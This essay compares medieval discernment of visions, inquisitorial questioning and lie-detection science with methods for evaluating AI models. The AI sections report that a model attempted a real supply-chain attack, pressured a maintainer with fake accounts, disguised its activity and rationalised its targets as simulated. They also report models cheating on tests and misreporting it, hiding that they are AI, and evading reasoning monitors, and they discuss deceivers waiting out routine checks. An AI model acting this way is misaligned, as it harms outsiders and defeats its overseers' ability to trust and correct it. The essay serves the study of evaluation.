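He also recognized that a truthful person could take a false message from a genuine experience. He believed that God sometimes gives a sudden comfort that no demon can imitate. But in the warm period afterwards, a person forms plans of her own and may credit them to God, so she should examine those plans carefully before acting on them.

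### Joan of Arc

Within about two years, one panel of churchmen cleared Joan of Arc and another condemned her. In the spring of 1429, Charles VII of France had theologians at Poitiers question her. She was a peasant of about seventeen who said that God had sent her to relieve Orléans, which the English were besieging. The theologians asked about her past, and the king kept her at court for about six weeks, where all sorts of people could observe her. The theologians reported that she was humble, devout and honest, and that they had found no evil in her. This did not show whether God had sent her, so they advised the king to send her to Orléans, where she had promised to give a sign. The English abandoned the siege on 8 May.

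Both sides could explain away whatever result this test produced. The Duke of Bedford, who governed English-held France, blamed the defeat on sorcery. A tract from that same May, which many but not all historians attribute to Gerson, defended Joan. Its author argued that even if she later failed, her victories would not have been the devil's work, because God might be punishing the French for their ingratitude. Theologians had good biblical authority for this reasoning. Jonah had announced that Nineveh would fall in forty days, but the city repented and survived, and no one called Jonah a false prophet.

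Joan did fail later. Her attack on Paris collapsed that September, and in May 1430 Burgundian troops captured her and sold her to the English. Pierre Cauchon, a bishop loyal to the English, presided over her church trial at Rouen in 1431. The judges asked her, among other things, whether she had told her parish priest about her visions. She had told only a garrison commander and the king. This and her refusal to let the Church decide whether her voices were genuine counted against her under Gerson's fourth question.

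Paris was then in English hands, and the theologians of its university sent the court an opinion on Joan's revelations. They considered the purpose and manner of the revelations and Joan's character. They concluded that she had either invented the revelations or received them from evil spirits, which they named as Belial, Satan and Behemoth, and they did not raise the possibility that she was honestly mistaken.

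The predictions of Joan's voices could not settle the matter. She told the court that Saint Catherine had promised her deliverance through a great victory and told her not to worry about her martyrdom. Joan took "martyrdom" to mean her suffering in prison. The English burned her on 30 May. A sceptic could call the promise false, but a believer could say that it had come true in heaven.

The court that annulled the verdict against Joan of Arc in 1456 heard more than a hundred witnesses. It found fraud and errors of fact and law in the first trial, but it did not rule that her voices came from God. It had better evidence about the fraud than about the voices, because the fraud had left documents and living witnesses.

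### Gender, politics and learned behaviour

Edwards sorts modern scholarship on discernment into three approaches. Some historians concentrate on the theology, others on the political danger of prophets who criticised rulers and bishops, and others on gender. Those who study gender have plenty of evidence. Gerson, for example, wrote that everything a woman taught was suspect until someone had carefully examined it, much more so than a man's teaching. This was partly because women are "too easily seduced", as Voaden (1994) translates him in *God's Words, Women's Voices*.

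In Campagne's view, theologians used discernment to control people who claimed direct contact with God, as part of a longer contest between such people and the clergy. In 1423 Gerson ranked the legitimate examiners of doctrine, starting with a general council of the Church and the pope and ending with people who had the miraculous gift of discernment that Paul described. Campagne also argues that Gerson's method was so full of objections and doubts that using it tended to lead to condemnation. Printers later bound Gerson's treatise with the *Malleus maleficarum*, the witch-hunters' manual. Edwards warns against interpreting Gerson's time through the later witch-hunts. She stresses that he and his contemporaries were also concerned with pastoral care, including what to do about ghosts.

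Political loyalty is the obvious explanation for why the two panels that examined Joan disagreed, although the Rouen judges also knew about her defeats and had her answers under long questioning. Her sex alone cannot explain the disagreement, since both panels were judging the same woman, but it did shape the charges, which included wearing men's clothes.

Voaden argues that the rules of discernment also told a visionary how to behave and how to describe what she had seen, and that women who mastered them could gain authority. Bridget of Sweden did so with the help of her spiritual director, Alfonso of Jaén, who attached a treatise on discernment to her revelations. Margery Kempe, an English visionary of the next generation, knew the rules less well and followed them less consistently, which Voaden thinks is why people had such mixed feelings about her.

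If visionaries learn to be humble, patient and obedient because examiners look for those qualities, then Gerson's criteria partly measure who has been coached well. Coaching does not make a vision false, but it makes good behaviour weaker evidence that the vision is genuine. Campagne describes a similar problem. Augustine had taught that the devil could not fake visions without images or sounds. During the later boom in female mysticism, many would-be saints and their spiritual directors tried to use this teaching to show that their private revelations were not the devil's work.

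### The Vatican's 2024 norms

Church officials gradually claimed less for their methods. According to Campagne, towards the end of the early modern period official writing stopped describing discernment as a miraculous gift and treated it as a human skill based on probabilities. Its conclusions could be wrong, and nobody was obliged to believe them.

In May 2024 the Vatican's doctrinal office took this further. Under the office's 1978 norms, a bishop investigating an apparition could declare that it was supernatural, that it was not, or that neither had been established. Under the new norms he chooses from six conclusions and needs the office's approval before announcing one. The most favourable is *nihil obstat*, "nothing stands in the way", which allows people to take part in the devotion without certifying the apparition's origin. Four others range from a call for caution to an outright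 ban. The last is a declaration that the phenomenon is not supernatural. No one may now declare an apparition supernatural unless the pope makes an exception.

Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, who heads the office, said the old system had officially resolved no more than six cases since 1950. It had also produced contradictory rulings. In Amsterdam, a woman reported visions of Mary beginning in 1945. A bishop declined to recognise them in 1956, a successor declared them supernatural in 2002, and the Vatican reaffirmed the original rejection in 2020.

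Bishops still look at much the same things as Gerson did, but they now conclude less from them. They consider the person's reputation, the doctrine and the effects on people's lives, and they watch for profit-seeking, immoral conduct and mental illness. In September 2024 the office gave a *nihil obstat* to Medjugorje, a Bosnian village where six young people had reported visions of Mary in 1981. It cited the conversions and other good results among pilgrims and left open whether Mary had appeared. This is a sensible use of results, because good ones can show that a pilgrimage is worth allowing even though sincere error might have produced them too. Clear evidence of fraud can still support a firm negative. American adjudicators work under the same limitation, since they have negative indicators but no positive test for allegiance.

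### Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026 the UK's AISI had to judge a model whose stated beliefs would have excused its conduct. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test of how well seven models could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a piece of data. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the 122 runs, models went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model.

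In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack. It tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source program so that anyone who installed the program would receive it. The model created fake accounts to pressure the program's maintainer, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI accepted some of the blame, because in a number of runs a faulty prompt had made the task look impossible within the rules, and nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone.

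In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", so it may have sincerely believed they were characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility for AISI. They returned to the moment just before the model submitted the malicious code, removed misleading words such as "persona" from the summary of its work so far, and let it carry on in a simulated environment. In some versions they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Separately, they stopped to ask the model about the maintainer.

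After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in all 25 runs. When the researchers also inserted a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25. Honest error therefore does not fully explain the attacks, since they continued after the additions had changed the model's answers.

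The researchers also catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument that the model made, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. When asked whether the maintainer was real, the model cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in 90% of its answers, and the maintainer's public mention of AI tools in 83%. Many human programmers have both. Sometimes it argued that a proper exercise would never let it attack a stranger, so the maintainer could not be real. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to finish the task, though they had no access to the training data that might confirm it. Motivated reasoning falls between lying and honest error. The nearest older case may be Gerson's visionary, who craves comfort until she perceives it.

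Ignatius's advice to follow the beginning, middle and end works unusually well here because the investigators could replay the transcript. In one experiment, they asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. The further it got with the task, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful conduct as important evidence of a fault in the model, even when the model reasons that nothing is real. Mythos 5 had reasoned this way about real people. OpenAI found that in 0.76% of its own internal use, models reasoned that they were in a simulation. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may accept this excuse, and Anthropic concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed a separate Mythos 5 incident for that reason.

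A model that correctly recognises a simulation and attacks a fictional person may have done no more than someone shooting enemies in a video game, so evaluators who follow the advice will sometimes count such cases against a harmless model. They are probably right to accept that risk with a model that has already falsely claimed to be in a simulation, since it can write "this is simulated" whether or not that is true. It is harder to say how much a simulated attack should count, because there are still few cases in which anyone can compare a model's behaviour in simulations with its behaviour towards real people.

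Good conduct in a test raises the reverse problem. The same researchers tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
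| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, and Anthropic has reported that biased reasoning has declined across its released models over time. But the newer models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of its runs, so their better results may come from real improvement or from recognising the test. GPT-5.5's perfect score is no more reassuring, because it mostly cited practical obstacles as its reasons for stopping, while Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that the attack was harmful or outside the task.

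### An agent that waits

Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is a deceiver, and watches it do 300 routine tasks without a fault. If a deceiver has a 1% chance of slipping on each task, it would get through all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The odds of deception therefore fall from 1:9 to about 1:180, or roughly 0.5%. But if a deceiver would never slip on routine tasks, because it is waiting for an occasion that matters, the examiner learns nothing from the clean record, just as an examiner learns nothing from a rehearsed liar's calm. The chance of deception stays at 10% however many routine tasks the model completes.

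A clean record can also mislead when the agent is not waiting for a chance to misbehave. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. Someone who watched five of those runs at random would have had about a 30% chance of seeing no such actions. Mythos 5 does not appear to have been waiting for an opportunity. It kept looking for ways to complete a hard task after the ordinary methods failed, and routine work would have given it little occasion to do that.

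An examiner can expand the agent's access in small steps. A deceiver must then either pass up a series of worthwhile opportunities or reveal itself while the damage is still limited. This works against an agent that wants many small gains or is unsure that a better chance will come. An agent that cares only about the largest gain, and expects to reach it, can pass up all the smaller ones, as Ignatius's evil spirit does when it recommends prayer.

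People can also limit what any agent gains by deceiving them, as the *Didache*'s two-night rule did, or judge each act on its merits. The maintainer who rejected Mythos 5's code did not need to know who had written it or what the writer believed. Judging acts this way protects people only if someone can recognise a harmful act before it takes effect, and AISI admitted that the margin had been narrow in several cases. Ignatius's method of tracing a deception back to where it turned bad is very useful once an agent has revealed its intentions, but people can use it only after a bad outcome, and they must be able to recover from the first one.

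## Questioning someone who has prepared evasions

The Waldensians would have done well by most of Gerson's criteria. Their movement of lay preachers began in Lyon in the 1170s, and the Church condemned them for preaching without permission and for some of their beliefs. Around 1260 an anonymous churchman of Passau, in Bavaria, explained how to recognise them. According to Kras's *The System of the Inquisition in Medieval Europe* (2020), he said they dressed modestly, lived by manual work, kept out of taverns and avoided lying. They also went to church and confessed to priests, which he considered a pretence. Many devout Catholics had the same habits, so inquisitors had to rely on questioning.

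### Bernard Gui's suspect

Bernard Gui, a Dominican friar, was inquisitor at Toulouse from 1307 to 1324 and wrote a manual, the *Practica*, for his successor. He warned that Waldensians were very hard to question and included a sample interrogation based on an older handbook. The suspect says that he believes whatever a good Christian believes. Asked who is a good Christian, he says someone who believes what the Church teaches. Asked what he means by the Church, he invites the inquisitor to explain and then says he believes that too, so every answer is orthodox but the inquisitor has supplied all the content.

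The oath was more useful, because Waldensians held that Christ had forbidden swearing. A preacher would refuse to swear and so give himself away. An ordinary follower would offer to swear if the judge ordered it, hoping that the judge would then bear the sin. According to the manuals, the judge should reply that he was not ordering anything but would listen if the man chose to swear. This made the oath an index in Jervis's sense, because taking it was a sin by a Waldensian's beliefs but not by a Catholic's. It was useless against a heretic who did not mind swearing falsely.

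Other supposed signs were much weaker. The handbook that Gui used treats "I am a simple man" as a trick, but a frightened Catholic villager who had never studied theology might say the same. The manuals do not show how many suspects used tricks, because they describe how an inquiry ought to go, as *The Interpretation of Gui's Practica and Eymerich's Directorium* (2019) points out.

Gui also had a list of 24 questions for Waldensians. Most were about events, such as whether the suspect had seen the preachers, where and how often, who else was there, and whether he had given them money or a bed. Other people might remember a meeting, so an inquisitor could check the suspect's account against theirs, but he could test a statement of belief only by asking the suspect to say more. According to Kras, inquisitors doubted a suspect's sincerity if he left out details they already had from other witnesses,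 and they returned to doubtful parts of his testimony, sometimes over several years.

A fixed list of questions can also produce false evidence of the heresy it describes. In the fourteenth century, clergy in Germany accused lay religious men and women, known as beghards and beguines, of belonging to a heretical sect called the Free Spirit. The historian Robert Lerner found that the clergy had largely invented the heresy. When an examiner asks every suspect about the same errors, they tend to answer in his terms, and he may mistake their agreement for confirmation.

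### Eymerich's ten evasions

Nicholas Eymerich, an inquisitor in Aragon, finished his *Directorium inquisitorum* in 1376. The University of Notre Dame's *Introduction to inquisitorial manuals* warns against exaggerating its importance, since inquisitors never had a standard manual and the Spanish Inquisition mostly followed its own instructions. But Eymerich's manual describes the contest between examiner and suspect very clearly, and the canon lawyer Francisco Peña republished it in 1578 with a long commentary. Eymerich listed ten ways heretics avoided a straight answer.

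| Evasion | What the suspect does |
|---|---|
| Equivocation | Says he believes in the holy Church, meaning his own |
| Added condition | Believes a doctrine "if God wills it", while thinking that God does not |
| Turning the question back | Asks what the inquisitor believes, then agrees |
| Feigned surprise | Asks what else anyone could possibly believe |
| Twisting the words | Answers a slightly different question from the one asked |
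| Changing the subject | Starts talking about something else |
| Self-justification | Says he is a simple man who cannot follow such questions |
| Feigned illness | Becomes too weak to go on |
| Feigned madness | Talks nonsense |
| Show of holiness | Relies on humble clothes and a pious manner |

Eymerich answered with ten countermeasures. The first is to keep bringing the suspect back to the question until his meaning is clear (*Cautelæ inquisitorum decem contra hæreticorum cavillationes et fraudes*, 2019, in Latin and English). Eymerich's example is a man who says he believes in one holy Catholic Church. This could mean the Roman Church or the man's own sect, so the inquisitor asks which church he means and who presides over it. If he says the pope, the inquisitor asks where that pope lives now.

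Each question removes a possible double meaning. A heretic might privately call his sect the Catholic Church and its leader the pope, but that leader did not live in the papal palace at Avignon. By the third question he has to name the wrong place, refuse to answer or lie. This puts pressure on someone who, like the Waldensians, is willing to mislead but thinks lying is a sin. A suspect who is willing to lie can pass by answering "Avignon."

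Several of the other countermeasures have more than one step. In order, they tell the inquisitor to:

- speak gently, say that he already knows everything, and put most of the blame on whoever taught the suspect;
- leaf through the record and announce that it contradicts him, or look up from a document in astonishment at his denial, keeping to generalities so that he does not discover how little it contains;
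- say that he must leave on a long journey and that the suspect will have to wait in irons;
- multiply the questions until the suspect confesses or contradicts himself;
- improve his food and send respectable visitors to gain his trust and advise him to confess;
- promise him "grace";
- send in a former associate who poses as a heretic who recanted out of fear, and have this man stay the night while hidden witnesses and a notary listen.

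The promise of grace is itself an equivocation. The suspect would take "grace" to mean a pardon, but Eymerich explained that everything done to convert a heretic is grace, including his penance. Peña thought that even a small reduction in the penalty would keep the promise. Peña also allowed the informer to pretend to be a heretic, provided that he never said he was one, since that would be a lie. The inquisitors were avoiding outright lies while still deceiving people, as did the heretics they condemned for it.

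### Why a trick spoils the answer

A suspect's answer about where the pope lives depends on what he means by the pope, and his answer to a bluff depends on whether he believes it. If an innocent man thinks that his neighbours have already sworn to his guilt and that he will be pardoned if he confesses, he has good reason to confess. The gentle speech even gives him a story, in which a wicked teacher misled him. When he repeats it, the inquisitor cannot tell whether he already knew it or got it from the speech.

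Asking about the same matter repeatedly does similar damage without any lie. Eymerich warned that if an inquisitor does this often enough, almost everyone will give varying answers. By his account, contradictions produced this way have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Yet a contradiction could give legal grounds for torture, and CIA officers later gave contradictions great weight when they questioned Yuri Nosenko.

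Melissa Russano and colleagues measured the effect of the gentler tricks in a 2005 experiment. They gave students logic problems and induced some of them to cheat by giving an answer to a partner who asked for it. An interviewer then accused every student of cheating. With plain questioning, 46% of the guilty students and 6% of the innocent ones signed a confession. When the interviewer offered sympathetic excuses and a deal, the figures rose to 87% and 43%. The two tactics nearly doubled the rate of true confessions, but they lowered the likelihood ratio of a confession from about 8 to 2. If one suspect in ten were guilty, most confessions obtained with both tactics would be false. Suspects in heresy trials faced far greater danger than these students, which probably put more pressure on the innocent as well.

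### How well people recognise lies

Gui and Eymerich assumed that a skilled examiner could tell when someone was pretending. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of about 200 studies in which nearly 25,000 people judged whether a speaker was lying. The judges, who had no special equipment or background information, were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Professionals such as police officers did no better than students.

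The judges tended to believe what they heard. They recognised 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies. Because they mistook the other 39% of true statements for lies, a judgment of "lying" has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 (47/39). An examiner who began with a 10% suspicion should raise it to only about 12% after one such judgment.

Critics object that most of these experiments used trivial lies, which give a liar little reason to be nervous. Maureen O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed studies of police officers in 2009 and found that the officers were about 67% accurate in judging high-stakes lies, compared with 55% for low-stakes ones. However, Bond and DePaulo found that speakers with a strong motive to be believed looked more deceptive whether or not they were lying, and an innocent person accused of a serious crime has such a motive.

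A better objection is that most of the judges could only watch, and could not ask questions or check answers. When Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked 202 students in 2002 how they had discovered a lie in real life, most described learning the truth later, from other people, physical evidence or a confession. Fewer than 2% had relied only on how the liar behaved at the time. In a 2014 experiment by Timothy Levine and colleagues, five professional interrogators questioned 89 students about cheating in a quiz and judged about 98% of them correctly. The study was small, the offence was simple, and the interrogators reached that accuracy partly by obtaining confessions. But it suggests that the 54% figure measures how well people detect lies when they can only watch, and that a skilled questioner can do much better.

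### Holding back what the examiner knows

An examiner can improve on watching a suspect by withholding the evidence until the suspect has committed himself to an account. Psychologists call this the strategic use of evidence. Suppose someone stole a wallet from a briefcase in a shop, and the police found a man's fingerprints on the briefcase. If they tell him at once, he can say that he moved it to reach a shelf, whether or not he took the wallet. Suppose they instead ask him to describe his visit and whether he touched anything. An innocent man has no reason to leave out the briefcase, but a thief has to guess what the police know, and he will often say that he never went near it. The interviewer reveals the fingerprints only after giving him every chance to mention the briefcase.

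Maria Hartwig and colleagues tried this in Sweden in 2006 with 82 police trainees, each of whom questioned one mock suspect. The innocent suspects had handled the briefcase too, so the fingerprints alone could not show who was guilty. Trainees who had learned the technique judged 85% of the suspects correctly, compared with 56% for those who had not.

In a 2014 review of such experiments, Hartwig, Pär Anders Granhag and Timothy Luke measured how far suspects' statements conflicted with the evidence. The averages for liars and truth-tellers were about 1.9 standard deviations apart (an effect size, or *d*, of 1.9) when interviewers used the technique and 1.1 apart when they did not. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off halfway between the averages would sort about 83% of suspects correctly with the technique and 70% without it.

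These effects are large for psychology, but there are several reasons to expect smaller ones in practice. A fairly small group of researchers ran most of the experiments. The suspects were usually volunteers who had followed instructions to steal something a few minutes earlier, and the evidence against them was always accurate. In a real case, an honest person may have forgotten the briefcase, or the fingerprint examiner may have made a mistake. A practised criminal can say nothing, or keep his story vague until he has heard the evidence. When Luke and colleagues trained American officers in 2016, the trained group judged about 65% of suspects correctly and the untrained group 43%, which is a useful gain from a lower baseline.

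Unlike Eymerich's bluff, this technique uses real evidence, which the interviewer withholds at first. An innocent suspect therefore gains nothing by changing a true story, and he eventually hears the evidence and can explain it. Inquisitors gained some of the same advantage by comparing a suspect's statements with testimony he had not heard. But they usually kept the witnesses' names from him, because friends of accused heretics had killed some witnesses, so a man accused by a malicious neighbour had no good way to answer the charge.

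### Asking a model unrelated questions

In 2023 Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed a way to detect a language model's lies that doesn't require the questioner to know the truth about the subject. They instructed models to lie about simple facts. Immediately after the suspected lie, they asked a fixed set of 48 yes-or-no questions. Many were unrelated to the lie, and some had no clear answer. They trained a simple classifier, a logistic regression, to tell from the answers whether the model had just lied.

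No single answer revealed the lie. The idea was that a model that has just lied will also answer other questions slightly differently, and that the classifier can add up many small differences. It worked very well on the kind of lie it was trained on, and well above chance on some other models and on lies told in new situations, such as a salesman's. However, the researchers had asked for most of the lies, so the classifier may have been detecting that a model was playing the role of a liar. The results also came from models that are now long out of date. The method has since served mostly as a baseline for newer detectors, many of which examine a model's internals.

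### Asking a model whether it is an AI

Examiners can also ask directly. In June 2026 AISI published *RealityTest*, a study of whether AI systems disclose that they are AIs when a user asks. The answers are easy to score because the researchers know that every subject is an AI.

They first gave 784 participants from 49 countries descriptions of conversations, such as a bank's customer service chat or a dating site, and asked what they would say next to find out whether the other party was a person. The participants produced 3,152 typed or spoken questions in five languages. Only 31% of these were direct. Another 18% were about the other party's life, such as whether he was married, and 11% were requests for something a machine might not manage, such as a video call. People were less likely to ask directly in the dating conversations, probably because a real match might take offence.

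The researchers then put the direct questions to 17 text models and six speech models, each playing a role whose description did not mention disclosure. The text models admitted to being an AI in 8% to 92% of their answers, and the speech models in 10% to 57%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate, and the OpenAI models GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 scored 13% and 86% respectively. The researchers also counted evasive replies as failures to disclose, so a model with a low score did not necessarily claim to be human in all its other answers.

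The wording of the question accounted for more of the variation than the choice of model did (26% against 18% for text, and 37% against 10% for speech). Even Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed less than half the time in reply to some of the questions. This is a problem for evaluators who write a few questions themselves or have a model write them. The participants' questions varied much more in meaning and wording than a set written mostly by an AI model. AISI concludes that tests built on such narrow sets will give a misleading picture of how models treat real users.

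Instructions had a stronger effect. With no role to play, the six best models disclosed that they were AI in 75% to 91% of their answers. When the researchers added the sentence "Never say you are AI" to the models' instructions, the rates fell to between 3% and 27%. In such a case the company running the service has prepared the evasion, and the model's answers to a user's questions reflect the company's instructions. In *Is This a Bot?*, Wynne tested eight leading models and found that all of them hid their identity when told to, and that seven also claimed to be human without being told to when the task rewarded it.

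Asking a model directly about its own conduct is not reliable either. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating in evaluations had tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably report this when asked. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI could check their answers against records of what they had done, as an inquisitor checked a suspect's answers against other witnesses. But it is harder to surprise a model with such a record than to surprise a thief who does not know whether the police have found his fingerprints, because a model that still has its own work in front of it can usually see much of what the examiner can see.

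### Starting the interview again

A story in the Greek version of the Book of Daniel shows why examiners question witnesses separately. Two elders accuse a woman named Susanna of meeting a lover under a tree. Daniel separates them and asks each what kind of tree it was. One says a mastic and the other an oak. They had agreed on the accusation but not on the tree, and neither could hear the other's answer.

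An examiner can do something similar with a single AI model by restarting it with no memory of the previous conversation. A human suspect learns from every question what the examiner is looking for, and he gets tired and muddled, which is why Eymerich could expect almost anyone to contradict himself. A restarted model carries over neither that knowledge nor any fatigue or confusion, so the examiner can change one word, ask again and see what difference that word makes.

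How much an examiner gains by repeating a question depends on why the answers vary. Suppose a model instructed to pose as a human admits the truth in 3% of its answers. If every answer has the same 3% chance of an admission, an examiner who asks one question 100 times, restarting the model each time, has a 95% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). But the average would also be 3% if three wordings in every hundred always worked and the others never did. Asking one randomly chosen wording 100 times would then give only a 3% chance of an admission, while asking 100 different wordings would still give about 95%. Phrasing had a large effect in *RealityTest*, which is a good reason to vary the question as well as repeat it.

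Asking many times also gives an innocent model more chances to say something incriminating. Suppose a model with a hidden fault confesses to it in 3% of its answers, and a model without the fault falsely confesses in 1%. After 100 restarts, the chance of at least one confession is 95% for the first model and 63% for the second, so a faulty model is only 1.5 times as likely as an innocent one to have confessed at least once. The examiner should count the confessions instead. In 10,000 answers he can expect about 300 from the faulty model and 100 from the innocent one, a difference far too large to be chance. To interpret the count, he must know how often an innocent model confesses, which he can measure by putting the same questions to models he knows do not have the fault. Inquisitors could not ask a suspect the same question 10,000 times or compare his answers with those of an innocent copy.

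Restarting a model a hundred times provides less independent testimony than questioning a hundred witnesses, because every copy has had the same training and, if the operator's instructions are part of the test, receives the same instructions. A model trained to deny something may deny it in much the same way each time, as the two elders in the story of Susanna could have done if they had agreed on the tree beforehand. The examiner then has to ask about details that the training did not cover, in separate conversations, and compare the answers with each other and with any available records.

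## Reading signs the subject is supposed not to control

A suspect who has rehearsed every answer may still blush, sweat or fall into a fit, so examiners have hoped to learn what suspects are hiding by watching their bodies. AI researchers hope to do something similar by examining the numbers a model computes while it writes an answer.

### Possessed bodies

Gerson wanted examiners to study a visionary's whole life, but most people judged her by what they could see. In *Discerning Spirits*, the historian Nancy Caciola (2015) used saints' lives, medical treatises and exorcists' manuals to study how medieval people distinguished divine from demonic possession. Nobody could see a spirit, and she found that observers came to rely on judging the possessed person's body.

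Divine and demonic possession looked the same. Caciola's 2000 article *Mystics, Demoniacs, and the Physiology of Spirit Possession* describes Ida of Louvain, a wine merchant's daughter who lived as a recluse in her parents' house in the late thirteenth century. One day Ida wrapped herself in a dirty rag, put a mat over her shoulders and paraded through the most crowded markets in town. People thought she had gone mad and eventually tied her up. According to the admiring account of her life, Christ had come to her as a beggar, opened her chest and moved into her heart. Nobody else had seen the beggar, only Ida's trances, convulsions and strange bleeding, which were also the usual symptoms of demonic possession. If both kinds of possession produce convulsions equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1, and seeing convulsions doesn't help tell them apart.

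Medical theory did little to help examiners identify a spirit. Physicians thought women's bodies were softer and more porous than men's, but this explained only why a spirit might enter a woman. By the fifteenth century churchmen tended to assume that any spirit inside a person was a demon. This made cases easier to decide by raising the assumed base rate of demons, without making the signs any more reliable.

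Some signs were harder to produce. An article on the history website Brewminate says that many saints' lives describe possessed people who spoke languages they had never learned or revealed other people's secret sins. Neither illness nor ordinary fraud easily explains that, so it was fair evidence of a spirit to anyone who believed in spirits. It did not show whether the spirit was good or evil, since the Holy Spirit had also made the apostles speak foreign languages at Pentecost. Whoever judged the case also had to know what the person could have picked up in ordinary life, because a girl who went to Mass every day, for example, had heard a lot of Latin.

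### The Devil's mark

Witch-hunters believed in a sign that only the guilty carried. According to ScotlandsPeople, Scotland's official genealogy service, people thought the Devil marked his followers when they made a pact with him, in a parody of baptism. The mark could be a visible blemish or a numb spot. Interrogators, or travelling professionals called prickers, searched for numb spots by sticking pins into the suspect.

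The mark was in theory an excellent index, because the witch had not made it, could not remove it and might not know where it was. But nearly everyone has a mole or a scar. The pricker also decided when to stop looking, and a pricker who tries enough places on a frightened, exhausted person will probably find one where she does not flinch.

Some prickers had a financial reason to find witches. At least 660 people in Scotland faced public accusations of witchcraft within sixteen months in 1661 and 1662, as Levack found in *The Great Scottish Witch Hunt of 1661–1662* (2014). During this period, officials in Moray, in the north, hired Christian Caddell, a woman passing as a man, as a pricker for a year. According to the University of Edinburgh's database of witchcraft cases, her terms were six shillings a day plus £6 for every witch found guilty, so each conviction earned her as much as twenty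 days' work. She said she could also recognise witches by looking into their eyes, and had learned her skill by watching another pricker, John Kincaid. By the end of August 1662 the authorities had jailed her in Edinburgh.

A few people at the time saw how weak such evidence was. The Paisley Repository's *A History of the Witches of Renfrewshire* reprints a 1678 treatise by Sir George Mackenzie, the king's advocate. Mackenzie believed in witches and thought they deserved to die, but he argued that no crime needed clearer proof. He recalled a woman who had seriously asked whether someone could be a witch and not know it. Her question was reasonable if a patch of numb skin could prove her guilt. Mackenzie had also noticed that local juries of neighbours convicted almost everyone who came before them. A pricker could therefore cite a long list of suspects whom the courts had convicted, but the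 list would have looked much the same if he had chosen them at random.

### How a polygraph test works

A polygraph records the subject's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance, which rises with sweating, while an examiner asks yes-or-no questions. None of these signals measures lying itself, so the examiner judges whether the subject is lying by comparing reactions to different questions. The National Academies' *Lie Detection and the Polygraph* describes three ways of choosing those questions.

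The oldest questioning method compares the subject's reactions to a relevant question, such as "Did you rob the bank on Friday?", and an irrelevant one, such as "Is today Monday?" A robber should react more to the relevant question, but so might an innocent person whom the police suspect of the robbery.

The comparison question test, also called the control question test, tries to deal with this by giving innocent people something else to worry about. Before the test, the examiner goes over all the questions with the subject, including one like "Have you ever stolen a small object from your place of work?" Many people have, and are tempted to deny it. In theory, an innocent man worries more about this question than about the bank, because he can truthfully deny the robbery. The robber worries more about the bank. The examiner compares the two reactions within the same person because some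 people sweat far more than others. A stronger reaction to the bank question suggests deception, or at least gives the examiner a reason to ask more.

An innocent man may not react as the theory predicts, because his liberty depends on the bank question and he may care very little about a stapler he took home in 1998. A hostile examiner can make this worse. Like Goffman's smuggler, who has learned what the customs officer is watching, a guilty man who knows how the test works can deliberately strengthen his reaction to the comparison question, for example by biting his tongue.

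The third method, the concealed information test, avoids much of this. Suppose a burglar got in through a bathroom window and the police have told no one. The examiner asks the suspect whether the burglar came in by the front entrance, the kitchen door, the bathroom window, the balcony or a room on the second floor. An innocent person has no reason to react most to the window, so he will do it by chance about one time in five. With four such questions, he would react most to the right answer on all four in about one test in 625. The examiner can work out this false positive rate without assuming anything about how nervous innocent people are, as long as the details have not leaked and none of the right answers stands out. But the examiner has to know about a particular event, and an agency that wants to find out whether any of its staff are spies usually has no such event to ask about.

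Much of the polygraph's practical value comes from people's belief in it. Before the test, an examiner often asks the subject to lie about something trivial, then shows him that the machine detected the lie. Some of these demonstrations are tricks, similar to Eymerich's advice to leaf through the record and look astonished. They can produce confessions from guilty people who think the machine has already exposed them. The National Academies compare the polygraph to older rituals, such as placing a wafer on the suspect's tongue, which also worked partly because suspects believed in them. Such a confession may be useful, but it is not evidence that the machine can distinguish lies from truth.

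### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

In 1999 the US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, began requiring polygraph tests for about 1,300 employees, and a year later added several thousand more. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence for this use of the polygraph. All 57 studies it found good enough to use concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes that volunteers had committed on instruction.

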